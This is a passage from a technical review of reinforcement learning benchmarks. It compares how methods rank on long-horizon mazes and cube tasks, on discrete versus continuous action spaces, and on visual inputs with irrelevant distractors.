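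HIQL and GCIVL are the most useful pair to compare because the main difference between them is HIQL's split policy. With the ant, HIQL scores 24 points higher than GCIVL in the medium maze, 75 higher in the large one and 65 higher in the giant one, where GCIVL scores zero.

Maze size doesn't change which method comes first. QRL wins all three point mazes and HIQL wins all three ant mazes, so the winner depends on the body the agent controls. Size is also an imperfect measure of horizon, because the giant maze has a more complicated layout as well as longer paths.

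### Why long paths separate the methods

Many methods update each value estimate from the estimate for the next state, so errors can build up along a path. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with an artificial task called a combination lock. The agent must choose the correct one of two actions at each state in a long row, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. The training data covered every state and action evenly, so the agent did not need to explore.

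One experiment used locks of 256 to 4,096 states to compare ordinary DQN, which updates from one step ahead, with a version that adds up 64 steps of reward before using an estimate. As the lock grew, the one-step version got worse faster. The two versions matched their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Bigger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

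Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, shorten the chain further. Their method, DCRL, repeatedly splits a recorded path at its midpoint, learns the values of the short pieces first and then combines them. If H is the path length and n the number of steps in each update, the number of estimates in the chain is

- ⌈H/n⌉ − 1 for ordinary n-step updates
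- ⌈log₂(H/n)⌉ for DCRL

For a path of 3,000 steps, one-step updates need a chain of 2,999 estimates, 50-step updates need 59, and DCRL with n = 50 needs 6. On combination locks of 256 to 2,048 states, Jeon and Lee found that the errors in DCRL's values stayed fairly flat while those of two rival methods rose quickly. The comparison changed only the length of the task, so it is good evidence that horizon affects the methods differently, but it did not measure success at the task.

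### Rankings on the hardest tasks

Park, Frans and colleagues also trained four standard methods on some of OGBench's hardest tasks with up to a billion recorded steps, 1,000 times the usual amount. None solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on one that requires a robot arm to arrange eight cubes. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, didn't fix this.

Using several steps of reward in each update improved scores on many tasks, while a split policy like HIQL's made progress possible on the eight cubes. Park and colleagues combined the two in SHARSA, the only method in their comparison that made real progress on every task, although it didn't master them all.

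In *Transitive RL*, Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison, keeping almost everything fixed except the rule for learning values. Their own rule, TRL, splits each recorded path at a random point and combines the values of the two parts. In the giant humanoid maze, TRL succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 3% for one-step learning. On ten standard OGBench environments, not all of which have long tasks, TRL still had the best average, but its lead over the next method, IQL, was narrower.

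Jeon and Lee compared 14 methods on five of the hardest tasks. This table shows eight of the methods. TD updates values from one step ahead, and TD-n from several steps ahead. MC learns directly from how long the recorded journeys took. The puzzles require the robot arm to press buttons in the right combination.

| Task | TD | TD-n | MC | CRL | TRL | DCRL | HIQL | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
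| Giant humanoid maze | 3 | 78 | 79 | 62 | 79 | 93 | 25 | 42 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 5 buttons | 19 | 92 | 47 | 1 | 97 | 100 | 12 | 90 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 6 buttons | 13 | 53 | 37 | 0 | 51 | 87 | 4 | 55 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 1 | 22 | 0 | 37 | 62 | 74 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Average | 11 | 49 | 33 | 17 | 45 | 64 | 21 | 55 |

The ranking of methods varies widely among tasks labeled "long-horizon". CRL beats TD by 59 points in the maze and loses to it on both puzzles. DCRL leads on the maze and the puzzles, while SHARSA leads on the cubes. TRL scores 97 on one puzzle and 0 on both cube tasks. Averaged over the maze and puzzles alone, DCRL scores 93, TRL 76, TD-n 74 and SHARSA 62, so SHARSA drops from second place to fourth.

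The four-cube task has 100 million recorded steps, while the others have a billion. The DCRL scores also come from the researchers who designed it, and they chose its n separately for each task.

Horizon can't explain why the ranking of methods reverses between mazes and cubes. Jeon and Lee point out that the cube tasks have shorter horizons than the giant humanoid maze, yet methods with split policies do best on the cube tasks. Something else about arranging cubes must favour those methods, so a "long-horizon" average depends partly on how many cube tasks it includes.

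## Do methods rank differently with discrete and continuous actions?

Methods rank differently on Atari, where actions are discrete, than on the robot benchmarks, where they are continuous. Showing that the actions cause the difference is much harder, because rankings can also differ between two benchmarks with continuous actions. The one test that changes only the actions compares methods that researchers had tuned very unequally.

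### Why the action space matters to the algorithm

At each step, a value-based agent playing Atari can easily choose by comparing its value estimates for at most 18 joystick actions. The Control Suite's cheetah has six motors that each accept a range of real numbers, so an agent controlling it can't list every action and compare them.

The simplest remedy is to limit each motor to a few fixed levels. If the cheetah's six motors can each run only at full reverse, off or full forward, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, which the agent can compare. But d motors with n levels each give nᵈ combinations, and the network needs an output for every one, so nine levels would give the cheetah 531,441 actions.

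Other methods sample actions. TD-MPC2, for example, draws many candidate action sequences, scores them with its model, and then draws new candidates near the best ones. Purely random candidates stop working as the number of actions grows. In the three-step chain task that Chang and colleagues analyse, 1,000 random attempts have a 16% chance of finding the reward with 18 actions, but only about three in a million with 729. TD-MPC2 therefore takes some of its candidates from a learned policy.

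Actor-critic methods don't need a list of actions, because the actor outputs an action directly. TD3 trains the actor by adjusting its output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. This works well when the estimate changes smoothly with the action, but the actor can get stuck at a local peak.

MR.Q uses an actor for both discrete and continuous actions. On Atari, the actor scores each joystick action, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. During training, a smoothed version of that choice lets the critic's estimates guide the actor, as they do with continuous actions.

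### One method on four benchmarks

Fujimoto and colleagues trained MR.Q on 118 tasks with the same settings and ten runs per task. The 118 include the Control Suite tasks twice, once from state variables and once from pixels. The table lists mean scores for MR.Q and the methods compared with it. TD7 is a successor to TD3, and DrQ-v2 is an actor-critic method for learning from pixels.

| Method | Gym (TD3 = 1) | Control Suite, state variables | Control Suite, pixels | Atari (human = 1) |
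|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 835 | 602 | 2.54 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.76 | 530 | 463 | 3.74 |
| PPO | 0.45 | 254 | 110 | −0.09 |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.04 | 783 | 492 | – |
| TD7 | 1.57 | 566 | – | – |
| DrQ-v2 | – | – | 510 | – |
| Rainbow | – | – | – | 1.08 |

No method leads on all four benchmarks. Only MR.Q, DreamerV3 and PPO have scores on all of them, and PPO comes last every time. The order of the other two changes with the type of action. DreamerV3 scores lower than MR.Q on the three continuous benchmarks and higher on Atari, which has discrete actions, by mean, median and interquartile mean.

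Several differences between the benchmarks could explain this reversal. On Atari, DreamerV3 has 40 times as many parameters as MR.Q. Its Atari scores also come from its own developers, while Fujimoto and colleagues ran it on the other benchmarks with the settings its developers suggest for the Control Suite. Agents also trained for ten times as many frames on Atari as on the Control Suite. Pixel observations can't explain the reversal, because DreamerV3 also loses on the Control Suite from pixels.

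Rankings also differ between the two sets of robot tasks. TD7 beats TD-MPC2 by 1.57 to 1.04 on Gym but loses by 566 to 783 on the Control Suite, although both comparisons use continuous actions, state variables and the same physics simulator. On Gym's Hopper, a one-legged robot, even PPO scores higher than TD-MPC2 (3,022 to 2,081, with overlapping intervals). On the Control Suite task of keeping a hopper standing, TD-MPC2 scores 952 and PPO 128.

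Tuning probably accounts for some of this. Fujimoto and colleagues ran TD7 on the Control Suite with settings chosen for Gym. Gym episodes can also end early, and TD-MPC2 needed a separate version of its code to handle that.

The number of motors seems to matter a great deal within the Control Suite. Seven of the 28 tasks use the humanoid, with 21 motors, or the dog, with 38. No other body has more than 12. Splitting the state-variable scores this way gives:

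| Method | 21 tasks, up to 12 motors | 7 humanoid and dog tasks | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 873 | 723 | 835 |
| TD-MPC2 | 889 | 465 | 783 |
| TD7 | 695 | 182 | 566 |
| DreamerV3 | 704 | 8 | 530 |
| PPO | 327 | 33 | 254 |

MR.Q's entire lead over TD-MPC2 comes from the seven humanoid and dog tasks. TD-MPC2 is slightly ahead on the other 21 tasks, though about half of that lead comes from one task, hopper-hop. DreamerV3 learns almost nothing on the humanoid and dog tasks. The humanoid and dog have more motors than the other bodies, but they are also harder to balance, so the number of motors may not be the only cause.

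### Which parts of MR.Q matter where

Fujimoto and colleagues also changed MR.Q one part at a time, with five runs per task. MR.Q normally predicts a reward by spreading probability over a set of possible values, and one variant replaces this with a squared-error loss. Another trains the model on predictions one step ahead instead of five. A third updates the value estimates from one step of reward instead of three. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the mean score. Control Suite scores are divided by 1,000, and the Atari test was shorter than the main one.

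| Change | Gym | Control Suite, state variables | Control Suite, pixels | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error reward loss | +0.10 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.79 |
| Model predicts one step ahead | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| One step of reward per update | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.70 |

The columns use different units, so the signs are easier to compare than the sizes. On Gym, the first change may do nothing (95% interval −0.02 to 0.19), and the second gives a small gain (0.01 to 0.14). Both clearly hurt performance on Atari. Someone who tuned MR.Q only on Gym could reasonably adopt both changes and end up with a much worse Atari agent.

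The choice of reward loss probably has little to do with whether actions are discrete or continuous. Fujimoto and colleagues chose the probability version because it predicts sparse rewards better and copes with rewards of very different sizes, both of which are common in Atari. The squared-error loss also greatly reduced scores on some continuous tasks. The average score on the three Control Suite humanoid tasks fell from 577 to 127, although the score on Gym's Humanoid rose slightly, from 10,223 to 10,592.

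One-step rewards split the continuous benchmarks in the opposite way, lowering scores a lot on Gym and little on the Control Suite. Almost all of the loss on Gym came from Humanoid, where the score fell from 10,223 to 2,328. So the three changes to the same method had no consistent effect across the continuous benchmarks. The design study is good evidence that settings suit particular benchmarks, as Fujimoto and colleagues conclude, but it can't show which property of the benchmark is responsible.

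### The same games with a continuous joystick

A cleaner test would keep the games the same and change only the actions. The Continuous Arcade Learning Environment (CALE; Farebrother and Castro, 2024) makes this possible by adding continuous actions to the usual Atari software.

An Atari joystick moves freely, but the console registers only nine positions, which the fire button doubles to 18 possible events. In the continuous version, the agent outputs three numbers: how far to push the stick (0 to 1), the angle of the push, and a value for the fire button (0 to 1). A threshold turns these into one of the same 18 events, so the game behaves as before.

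A diagonal move needs both the horizontal and vertical parts of the push to exceed the threshold, so at 0.9 the agent can't move diagonally. Scores fell as the threshold rose, and Farebrother and Castro chose 0.5.

They trained SAC with this joystick and compared it with DQN after 200 million frames on 60 games, and with DER on the 26 Atari 100k games. SAC did far worse than both, with a human-normalised interquartile mean of 0.4.

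The discrete agents did better, and Farebrother and Castro think the likeliest reason is that researchers had tuned DQN and DER on Atari, but nobody had tuned SAC for the new joystick. SAC also started awkwardly, because its first actions centred on a half push to the right with the fire button half pressed, exactly on the threshold, and it kept a bias towards moving right. The discrete agents had a further advantage in many games because the software hid joystick actions that do nothing, leaving only four in Breakout, for example.

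DQN and SAC also differ in that only SAC has an actor, so Farebrother and Castro ran a discrete version of SAC on the ordinary 18 actions. It did much worse than the continuous version, the opposite of what we would expect if continuous actions were the handicap. But this comparison is also confounded, because the discrete version used a learning rate almost five times as high and batches twice as large, following earlier advice for discrete SAC.

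The overall gap does not hold in every game. In ten selected games, with five runs per game, SAC beat DQN on Asteroids, Bowling and Centipede, roughly matched it on Asterix, Boxing, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, and lost on Bank Heist, Breakout and Space Invaders. Farebrother and Castro found no link between these results and either the number of useful actions or the distribution of rewards. They suspect the results depend on how each game responds to actions and how hard it is to explore.

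The better exploration method differed between continuous and discrete SAC. Over 200 million frames with the continuous joystick, SAC did better when it sampled from its own policy than when it used ε-greedy exploration. On Atari 100k, discrete SAC did better with ε-greedy. The amounts of training differ, but this is still a reason to be careful about applying exploration results from one kind of action to the other.

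The joystick may also be a poor fit for actors that follow the critic's gradient, because a small turn of the stick usually changes nothing but at a threshold changes the whole move. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (Korkmaz, Bhuwania et al., 2025) drops the actor and uses a value network whose maximum is easy to find. This method roughly matched leading methods on standard robot tasks. It beat actor-critic methods when only some actions were allowed, a restriction that tends to make the values jump in a similar way. The continuous joystick would therefore be a natural place to test it.

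Castro noted in 2025 that the new version still doesn't support paddles, the dial controllers people originally used for Pong and Breakout. Continuous control would be most natural in those games, but in both versions the agent plays them through a few discrete moves.

### Actor-critic methods with discrete actions

Having an actor doesn't make SAC's poor results with 18 actions inevitable. Christodoulou adapted SAC to discrete actions in *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings* (2019) and reported scores competitive with the best model-free methods on Atari, without any tuning. But Zhou, Lin and colleagues found in *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) that discrete SAC was unstable and that its critic underestimated returns.

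Part of the problem seems to be SAC's design, which normally counts its bonus for randomness in the critic's estimates as well as in the actor's training. According to *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), removing the bonus from the critic's training, with no other change, makes the discrete version stable.

*Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added a discrete SAC actor to BBF, a strong value-based Atari agent, and the interquartile mean rose from 1.045 to 1.088. This small gain shows that adding an actor need not hurt performance. MR.Q's lead over Rainbow on Atari also suggests this, although the two differ in much more than the actor.

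### Value-based methods with continuous actions

The traffic also runs the other way. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, found a way to keep the grid without listing every combination. Their method, DecQN, gives each of the M motors its own short list of values and averages them:

Q(s, a) = [Q₁(s, a₁) + Q₂(s, a₂) + … + Q_M(s, a_M)] / M

The average is highest when every term is highest, so each motor can choose its own best level separately. The number of outputs then grows as d × n instead of nᵈ:

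| Body | Motors | Combinations of 3 levels | DecQN outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 6 | 729 | 18 |
| Quadruped | 12 | 531,441 | 36 |
| Humanoid | 21 | About 10 billion | 63 |
| Dog | 38 | About 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 114 |

On small bodies, ordinary DQN with the full grid did about as well as DecQN. On larger ones it ran out of memory.

DecQN, using only three action levels per motor, roughly matched two leading actor-critic methods, D4PG and DMPO, on Control Suite tasks from state variables, including the dog tasks. Each comparison used ten runs and one set of settings. On these tasks, at least, ranking actor-critic methods above value-based ones reflects how people usually build the value-based methods more than it reflects the difficulty of continuous actions.

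Such crude control works partly because most Control Suite tasks don't penalize effort. According to optimal control theory, the fastest way to reach a target is often to push as hard as possible one way and then the other. The body's inertia also smooths out the jerks.

DecQN's averaging loses information. Suppose two motors earn 1 for pushing the same way and −1 for pushing opposite ways. If each motor pushes in both directions equally often, both directions average zero for each motor, and DecQN has no basis for preferring either. Seyde and colleagues tested a harder game like this, and DecQN couldn't reliably solve it as a single decision when the penalty for a mismatch was large. It did solve a 1,000-step version in which the motors moved a point, because each motor's push could be matched to the point's observed speed.

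Coarse action grids fail more often when the reward penalizes large actions. In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) subtracted c times the sum of the squared actions from the reward at every step. With c = 0.1 and six motors, a controller limited to full forward and full reverse loses 0.6 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1. A fine grid avoids this penalty but makes exploration harder.

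To address this, the agent started with two levels per motor and moved to three, five and then nine as learning stalled. With penalties for effort, it reached better final performance than an agent with a fixed two-level grid and explored better than one with a fixed nine-level grid. It was competitive with D4PG and DMPO, and clearly ahead on the humanoid stand and walk tasks, though with only four runs per task.

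The limits show up outside the Control Suite. On a simulated robot arm whose actions set speeds rather than forces, two levels were too coarse, and the agent did well only after its grid grew. With a grid that grew from nine levels to 65, it matched D4PG on average. On MyoSuite, a set of simulated human limbs with 39 controls, Seyde and colleagues had to enlarge the original network because it was too small and overestimated its returns. The 2022 method also fell behind when learning to control the humanoid from pixels, although its best runs were competitive.

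*Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) tries to improve on uniform growth by adding levels only near those with high estimated value and removing poor ones. On eight Control Suite tasks with 2 to 12 motors, the method had the highest mean score on four and came within 1.1% of the best on three more. The paper's own tests showed that the selective grid wasn't the reason for these scores. The rule ended up activating every level, and dropping the removal step changed scores by at most 1.1%.

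Starting with a coarse grid mattered, since some runs collapsed when the agent had all nine levels from the beginning. Replacing ε-greedy exploration with a softer random choice lowered scores by 23% to 100%. The method also trains its network every step, while the DecQN and growing-grid baselines train every eight steps, which could explain much of its lead. All the baselines use discretised actions too, so the study ranks ways of building a grid and doesn't show how any of them compares with a continuous actor.

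## What happens to rankings when the input contains irrelevant content?

Irrelevant content can turn the best method into the worst. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) compared three world models on four control tasks, and their ranking by average score reversed when two coloured rectangles moved along the edge of the image. In other studies the ranking changed less, and some methods expected to fail did well. The effect depends largely on the kind of irrelevant content and on what each method trains its network to predict.

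### Kinds of irrelevant content

*The Distracting Control Suite* alters the Control Suite's images by putting a video behind the robot, changing the colours of objects and moving the camera. Each change can stay fixed for an episode (static) or vary from frame to frame (moving). *DMC-VB* applies the same changes to recorded robot data. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also uses Realistic ManiSkill, which places a robot arm in front of scanned images of real rooms.

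Distractors can also look like part of the task. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds up to eight moving look-alikes of the object that matters. For agents that learn from state variables, *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) adds up to 256 random numbers to the input.

| Irrelevant content | Benchmark or study | Present in training? | Present at test? |
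|---|---|---|---|
| Background, colour and camera | The Distracting Control Suite | With and without | Yes |
| Background, colour and camera | DMC-VB | Yes | Yes, with new examples |
| Real rooms, still within an episode | Realistic ManiSkill | Yes | Yes |
| Rectangles at the image edge | Byrd and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Look-alike objects | Shen and colleagues | With and without | Yes |
| Noise in state variables | Ni and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

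None of these tests includes distractors that respond to the agent, such as the robot's own shadow, or distractors that correlate with reward, such as a background that gets brighter whenever the robot runs faster. Both kinds are harder than the distractors tested.

### What each method should keep or discard

A network trained with a reconstruction loss uses capacity to model the background. Its representation of a thin robot arm should degrade most, because errors on a few pixels barely change the loss.

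Encoding a background that is unrelated to reward does not help a network lower a reward-prediction loss. But if the background correlates with reward, the network can learn to predict reward from the background.

A self-predictive loss doesn't require the network to reconstruct pixels, but the encoder can satisfy it by keeping anything predictable, such as a car crossing the background at constant speed. It can also do so by collapsing and keeping nothing.

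Ni and colleagues prove an ordering that helps explain these differences. Features that can predict the next observation can also predict the reward and the next compressed state, and features that can predict those two can also predict the return. The reverse doesn't always hold. Observation prediction therefore requires the encoder to keep the most information, including content the agent never needs.

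An inverse-dynamics loss trains the encoder to help predict which action the agent took between two successive images. A passing car doesn't help with this prediction, so the encoder can drop it. But the encoder might also drop a goal that the agent can't move, and it would tend to keep a distractor that responds to the agent.

Random cropping varies what appears at the edges of the image, so it should help against clutter there, but it does nothing about a video directly behind the robot or a change of colour.

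Novelty bonuses have a different problem, because a video playing in the background makes almost every screen new. Pseudo-counts could then stay near zero and the bonus near its maximum everywhere, so the bonus wouldn't guide exploration. A bonus for prediction error could attract the agent to any source of noise it can't learn to predict. None of the studies in the table tests exploration bonuses, so these are predictions.

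### The Distracting Control Suite in 2021

The first results on this benchmark compared SAC with QT-Opt, a value-based method that has no actor and chooses continuous actions by sampling candidates and refining the best ones. Each method was tested in three ways, without cropping, with one random crop per image (RAD), and with an average over two crops (DrQ). The table shows mean scores on six tasks after 500,000 steps, with five runs per task. The easy setting uses four background videos and small colour and camera changes. The medium setting uses eight videos and doubles the size of those changes.

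| Method | No distractors | Easy, static | Easy, moving | Medium, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 86 |
| SAC + RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 89 |
| SAC + DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 87 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 103 |
| QT-Opt + DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 102 |

With cropping, SAC and QT-Opt score about the same on clean images, but QT-Opt leads in both easy settings. Tuning may explain part of this, because the hyperparameters for SAC with DrQ came from experiments on clean Control Suite images, while those for QT-Opt came from experiments on state variables. In the medium, moving setting, both methods score barely higher than an agent whose camera points away from the robot.

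The three kinds of change also make each other worse. In the easy, moving setting, QT-Opt with RAD keeps 80% of its clean score when only the camera moves, 97% when only the colours change and 87% when only the background changes. With all three, it keeps 42%, compared with the 68% expected if the effects were independent. Testing one distractor at a time can therefore make a method look more robust than it is.

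In a separate experiment, the agents trained on clean images and saw distractors only at test time. They performed best with colour changes and worst with new backgrounds. Blending in less than 10% of a background video halved the scores of the best methods. Training with distractors helped against new backgrounds and camera movement but hardly at all against colour changes.

### Noise in state variables, and the conflict with sparse reward

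Ni and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on four Gym robots, adding between 16 and 256 random numbers to the state variables. Walker2d has only 17 real state variables, so 256 random numbers outnumber them 15 to 1. All the agents used TD3 and differed only in whether they had no extra loss, a self-prediction loss or an observation-prediction loss. Each version had 12 runs of 1.5 million steps.

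As the noise increased, scores fell much faster with observation prediction than with self-prediction. Plain TD3 did worse than both, although it doesn't predict the noise. An extra loss can therefore help with distractors even if part of it goes to predicting them. But every version did badly on Ant with 128 noise dimensions.

The order of the two losses reversed on 20 MiniGrid tasks, where the agent sees a small patch of a grid world and receives a reward only if it succeeds. Observation prediction ranked first, self-prediction second, and an agent with no extra loss last. Ni and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to consider self-prediction for tasks with distractors and observation prediction for tasks with sparse reward.

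The first half of that advice has better evidence than the second. Besides reward density, the MiniGrid tasks differ from the Gym tasks in their discrete actions, partial views and underlying agent. Ni and colleagues attribute the success of observation prediction on MiniGrid to clean, moderately sized and predictable observations, so the reversal may come from clean input instead of sparse reward. They also ran no task with both distractors and sparse reward, which is where the two pieces of advice conflict.

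Reconstruction can work poorly on long state vectors even without added noise. Freed and colleagues built a simulated swimmer with 100 links and 401 input numbers. Over four runs, DreamerV3, which uses reconstruction, improved only late in training, while their method learned faster and scored higher.

### Recorded data with distractors

Each *DMC-VB* dataset contains a million recorded steps. Most of the methods first train an encoder with an extra loss, freeze it, and then train a policy to copy the recorded actions. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, trains the encoder and policy together to copy the actions, without the extra loss.

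Behaviour cloning was the best method overall, though inverse dynamics matched it on the walking and running tasks. Image reconstruction, latent self-prediction and a frozen DINO encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs all did worse. On several of the datasets with distractors, only behaviour cloning and inverse dynamics kept high scores. Both train the encoder to predict actions, which fits the argument that the background doesn't help predict actions.

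The failure of self-prediction seems to contradict Ni and colleagues' results, but the two set-ups train the encoder differently. In their experiments, the self-predictive loss trains the encoder alongside the agent's own learning from reward. In *DMC-VB*, the encoder is trained on the self-predictive loss alone, so it gets no signal about which predictable content matters.

The comparison put DINO at a disadvantage. DINO takes 224 by 224 pixel images, and the researchers padded 64 by 64 images to reach that size, so the real image filled only 8% of the input. The scores are also each method's best during training, which favors unstable methods.

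Whether a separate representation stage helps also depends on how much expert data the agent has. With only 20 expert recordings, pretraining the encoder on a large set of mediocre recordings beat training on the expert data alone, especially with distractors.

### Does the old order hold for current world models?

Freed and colleagues found that DreamerV3, like the earlier Dreamer that Tomar and colleagues tested, does badly with moving backgrounds. Their own method, VIBES, keeps Dreamer's training procedure but replaces reconstruction with an objective that the network tries to maximise:

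log p(s′ | s, a) − log q(s′ | full history) + log p(r | s, a)

Here p is the model's prediction of the next compressed state s′ and the reward r from the current compressed state s and action a. The network q is an adversary that predicts s′ from everything the agent has observed so far. If the encoder discards information useful for predicting s′, q predicts s′ better than p does and the objective falls.

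An encoder that kept everything in its input would also do well on this objective. A fixed amount of noise on the encoder's output limits how much information the output can carry, which pushes the encoder to discard some.

These are mean scores on the Distracting Control Suite after 500,000 steps, with 95% confidence intervals. The methods also use different kinds of extra training, which the second column describes:

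| Method | How it learns features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | Reward and next state, with adversary | 701 ± 29 |
| VIBES without the adversary | Reward and next state | 606 ± 27 |
| HRSSM | Groups situations that behave alike | 599 ± 58 |
| CoRe | Contrastive loss | 586 ± 38 |
| VIBES with reconstruction | Rebuilds the image | 417 ± 49 |
| CURL | Contrastive loss | 391 ± 22 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | Cropping only | 343 ± 43 |
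| DreamerV3 | Rebuilds the image | 277 ± 10 |
| SAC + RAD | Cropping only | 270 ± 55 |
| DBC | Groups situations that behave alike | 68 ± 12 |

The version without the adversary makes essentially the same two predictions as Tomar and colleagues' baseline, and it still has a higher mean than every other method. But a method's family doesn't predict its score well. HRSSM and DBC both try to group situations that behave alike, yet they score 599 and 68. The scores for CoRe, CURL, QT-Opt and SAC come from earlier papers, so small differences from them mean little.

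The most useful comparison is between VIBES and its version with reconstruction, which share an architecture. Reconstruction lowers the mean score from 701 to 417, but its effect varies by task. It cuts the score on reacher from 930 to 360, barely changes cheetah run (489 to 469) and raises walker walk from 574 to 639. Freed and colleagues leave open when reconstruction stays competitive. Perhaps the cheetah and the walker fill more of the image than the reacher's thin arm, so reconstructing the image captures more of what matters.

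On Realistic ManiSkill, where the room behind the robot changes between episodes but not during them, the result is different:

| Method | Learned parameters | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, larger | 10.5 million | 607 ± 10 | 851 ± 70 |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 ± 69 | 757 ± 76 |
| DreamerV3, smaller | 0.7 million | 435 ± 87 | 105 ± 27 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 million | 284 ± 68 | 278 ± 78 |

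The larger DreamerV3 has the highest mean on both tasks, although its lead over VIBES is not statistically significant. HRSSM scores less than half as much as DreamerV3 on these two tasks, although it scores more than twice as much on the Distracting Control Suite. HRSSM's scores in this table come from its own paper, which weakens the comparison, but the gap is large.

DreamerV3 succeeded while still encoding the rooms. For each image of the Lift Cube task, Freed and colleagues found the five other images with the most similar compressed states. For DreamerV3, about 41% of these showed the same room, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% by chance. A still room may take little capacity to remember, and the larger network has plenty to spare. The smaller DreamerV3 does far worse on Turn Faucet, which fits this explanation, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to show that stillness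 is the cause.

### World models that never see a reward

Byrd and colleagues compared three models that learn only from recorded images and actions. Each predicts the next compressed state and then plans towards an image of the goal. LeWM guards against collapse by spreading out its compressed states, while SMWM uses an inverse-dynamics loss. CF-JEPA, their own model, uses both methods. It also splits the compressed state into a part that the actions affect and a part that they don't, and plans with only the first.

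The table shows the share of successful attempts on clean images and with two moving rectangles, which were also present in training:

| Task | LeWM, clean | SMWM, clean | CF-JEPA, clean | LeWM, rectangles | SMWM, rectangles | CF-JEPA, rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| PushT (push a block) | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
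| Cube (robot arm) | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

When the input contains irrelevant content, LeWM falls from first to last and CF-JEPA rises from last to first. LeWM's fall is far too large to be noise, and it shows that avoiding pixel reconstruction doesn't make a model robust. The order of SMWM and CF-JEPA depends almost entirely on Reacher, since they are nearly level on the other three tasks. Byrd and colleagues also chose CF-JEPA's loss weight for each task, and the clean scores for LeWM and SMWM come from those models' own papers.

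The cube task was a poor test of distractors because the agent controls the gripper's position directly and needs only the goal picture. Success didn't change even when the camera couldn't see the robot. In a different arm task that requires seeing the joints, CF-JEPA's lead over SMWM grew from 0.04 to 0.13 when the gripper had to come within 2 centimetres of the goal instead of 6.

### Pretrained visual encoders

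In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider and colleagues (2024) tested the expectation that an encoder pretrained on millions of varied images would handle irrelevant content better than one trained from scratch on a single task. They gave DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 a range of frozen encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. They trained the agents on ten tasks with varied colours, sizes and objects, then tested them on unseen variations.

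On average, the encoders trained from scratch beat every pretrained one, even on the unseen variations. The pretrained encoders seem to lack information about reward. Models that predicted reward less accurately tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.66), while error in predicting the next state was only weakly related to performance (−0.22). These variations are milder than a moving video, and some change the objects the agent must handle, so the study tests how well agents adapt to new appearances more than how well they filter out distractors.

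Shen and colleagues tested moving look-alikes directly. Their DINOv2-WM has a frozen pretrained encoder, while LeWM learns its encoder from scratch. Their own model, ConfigWM, also receives an instruction naming the colour of the target. The table shows success rates in per cent:

| Task | Look-alikes at test | LeWM, clean training | DINOv2-WM, clean training | LeWM, matched training | DINOv2-WM, matched training | ConfigWM, matched training |
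|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 0 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| Two-Room | 1 | 73 | 47 | 64 | 93 | 97 |
| Two-Room | 3 | 59 | 35 | 35 | 69 | 98 |
| Two-Room | 8 | 50 | 41 | 41 | 53 | 94 |
| Push-T | 0 | 81 | 59 | 81 | 59 | 49 |
| Push-T | 1 | 22 | 12 | 4 | 11 | 47 |
| Push-T | 8 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 36 |

In Two-Room, the encoder trained from scratch performs better when look-alikes appear only at test time, and the pretrained encoder performs better when they also appear in training. Papers comparing the two encoders' robustness should therefore state whether training included look-alikes. On Push-T, both nearly always fail when a single look-alike appears, and training with look-alikes makes LeWM worse. Each score comes from three evaluation seeds, which may not capture differences between training runs.

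ConfigWM outperforms the other models, but the comparison is unequal. Its encoder trained on pairs of cluttered and clean images, and it receives an instruction that identifies the relevant object. When Shen and colleagues gave it an instruction for the wrong object, its average success fell from 68% to 32%, close to the 29% achieved by random actions. The other models receive no instruction, so part of their difficulty is that the task doesn't specify which of several similar objects to follow.

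### Are added distractors too artificial?

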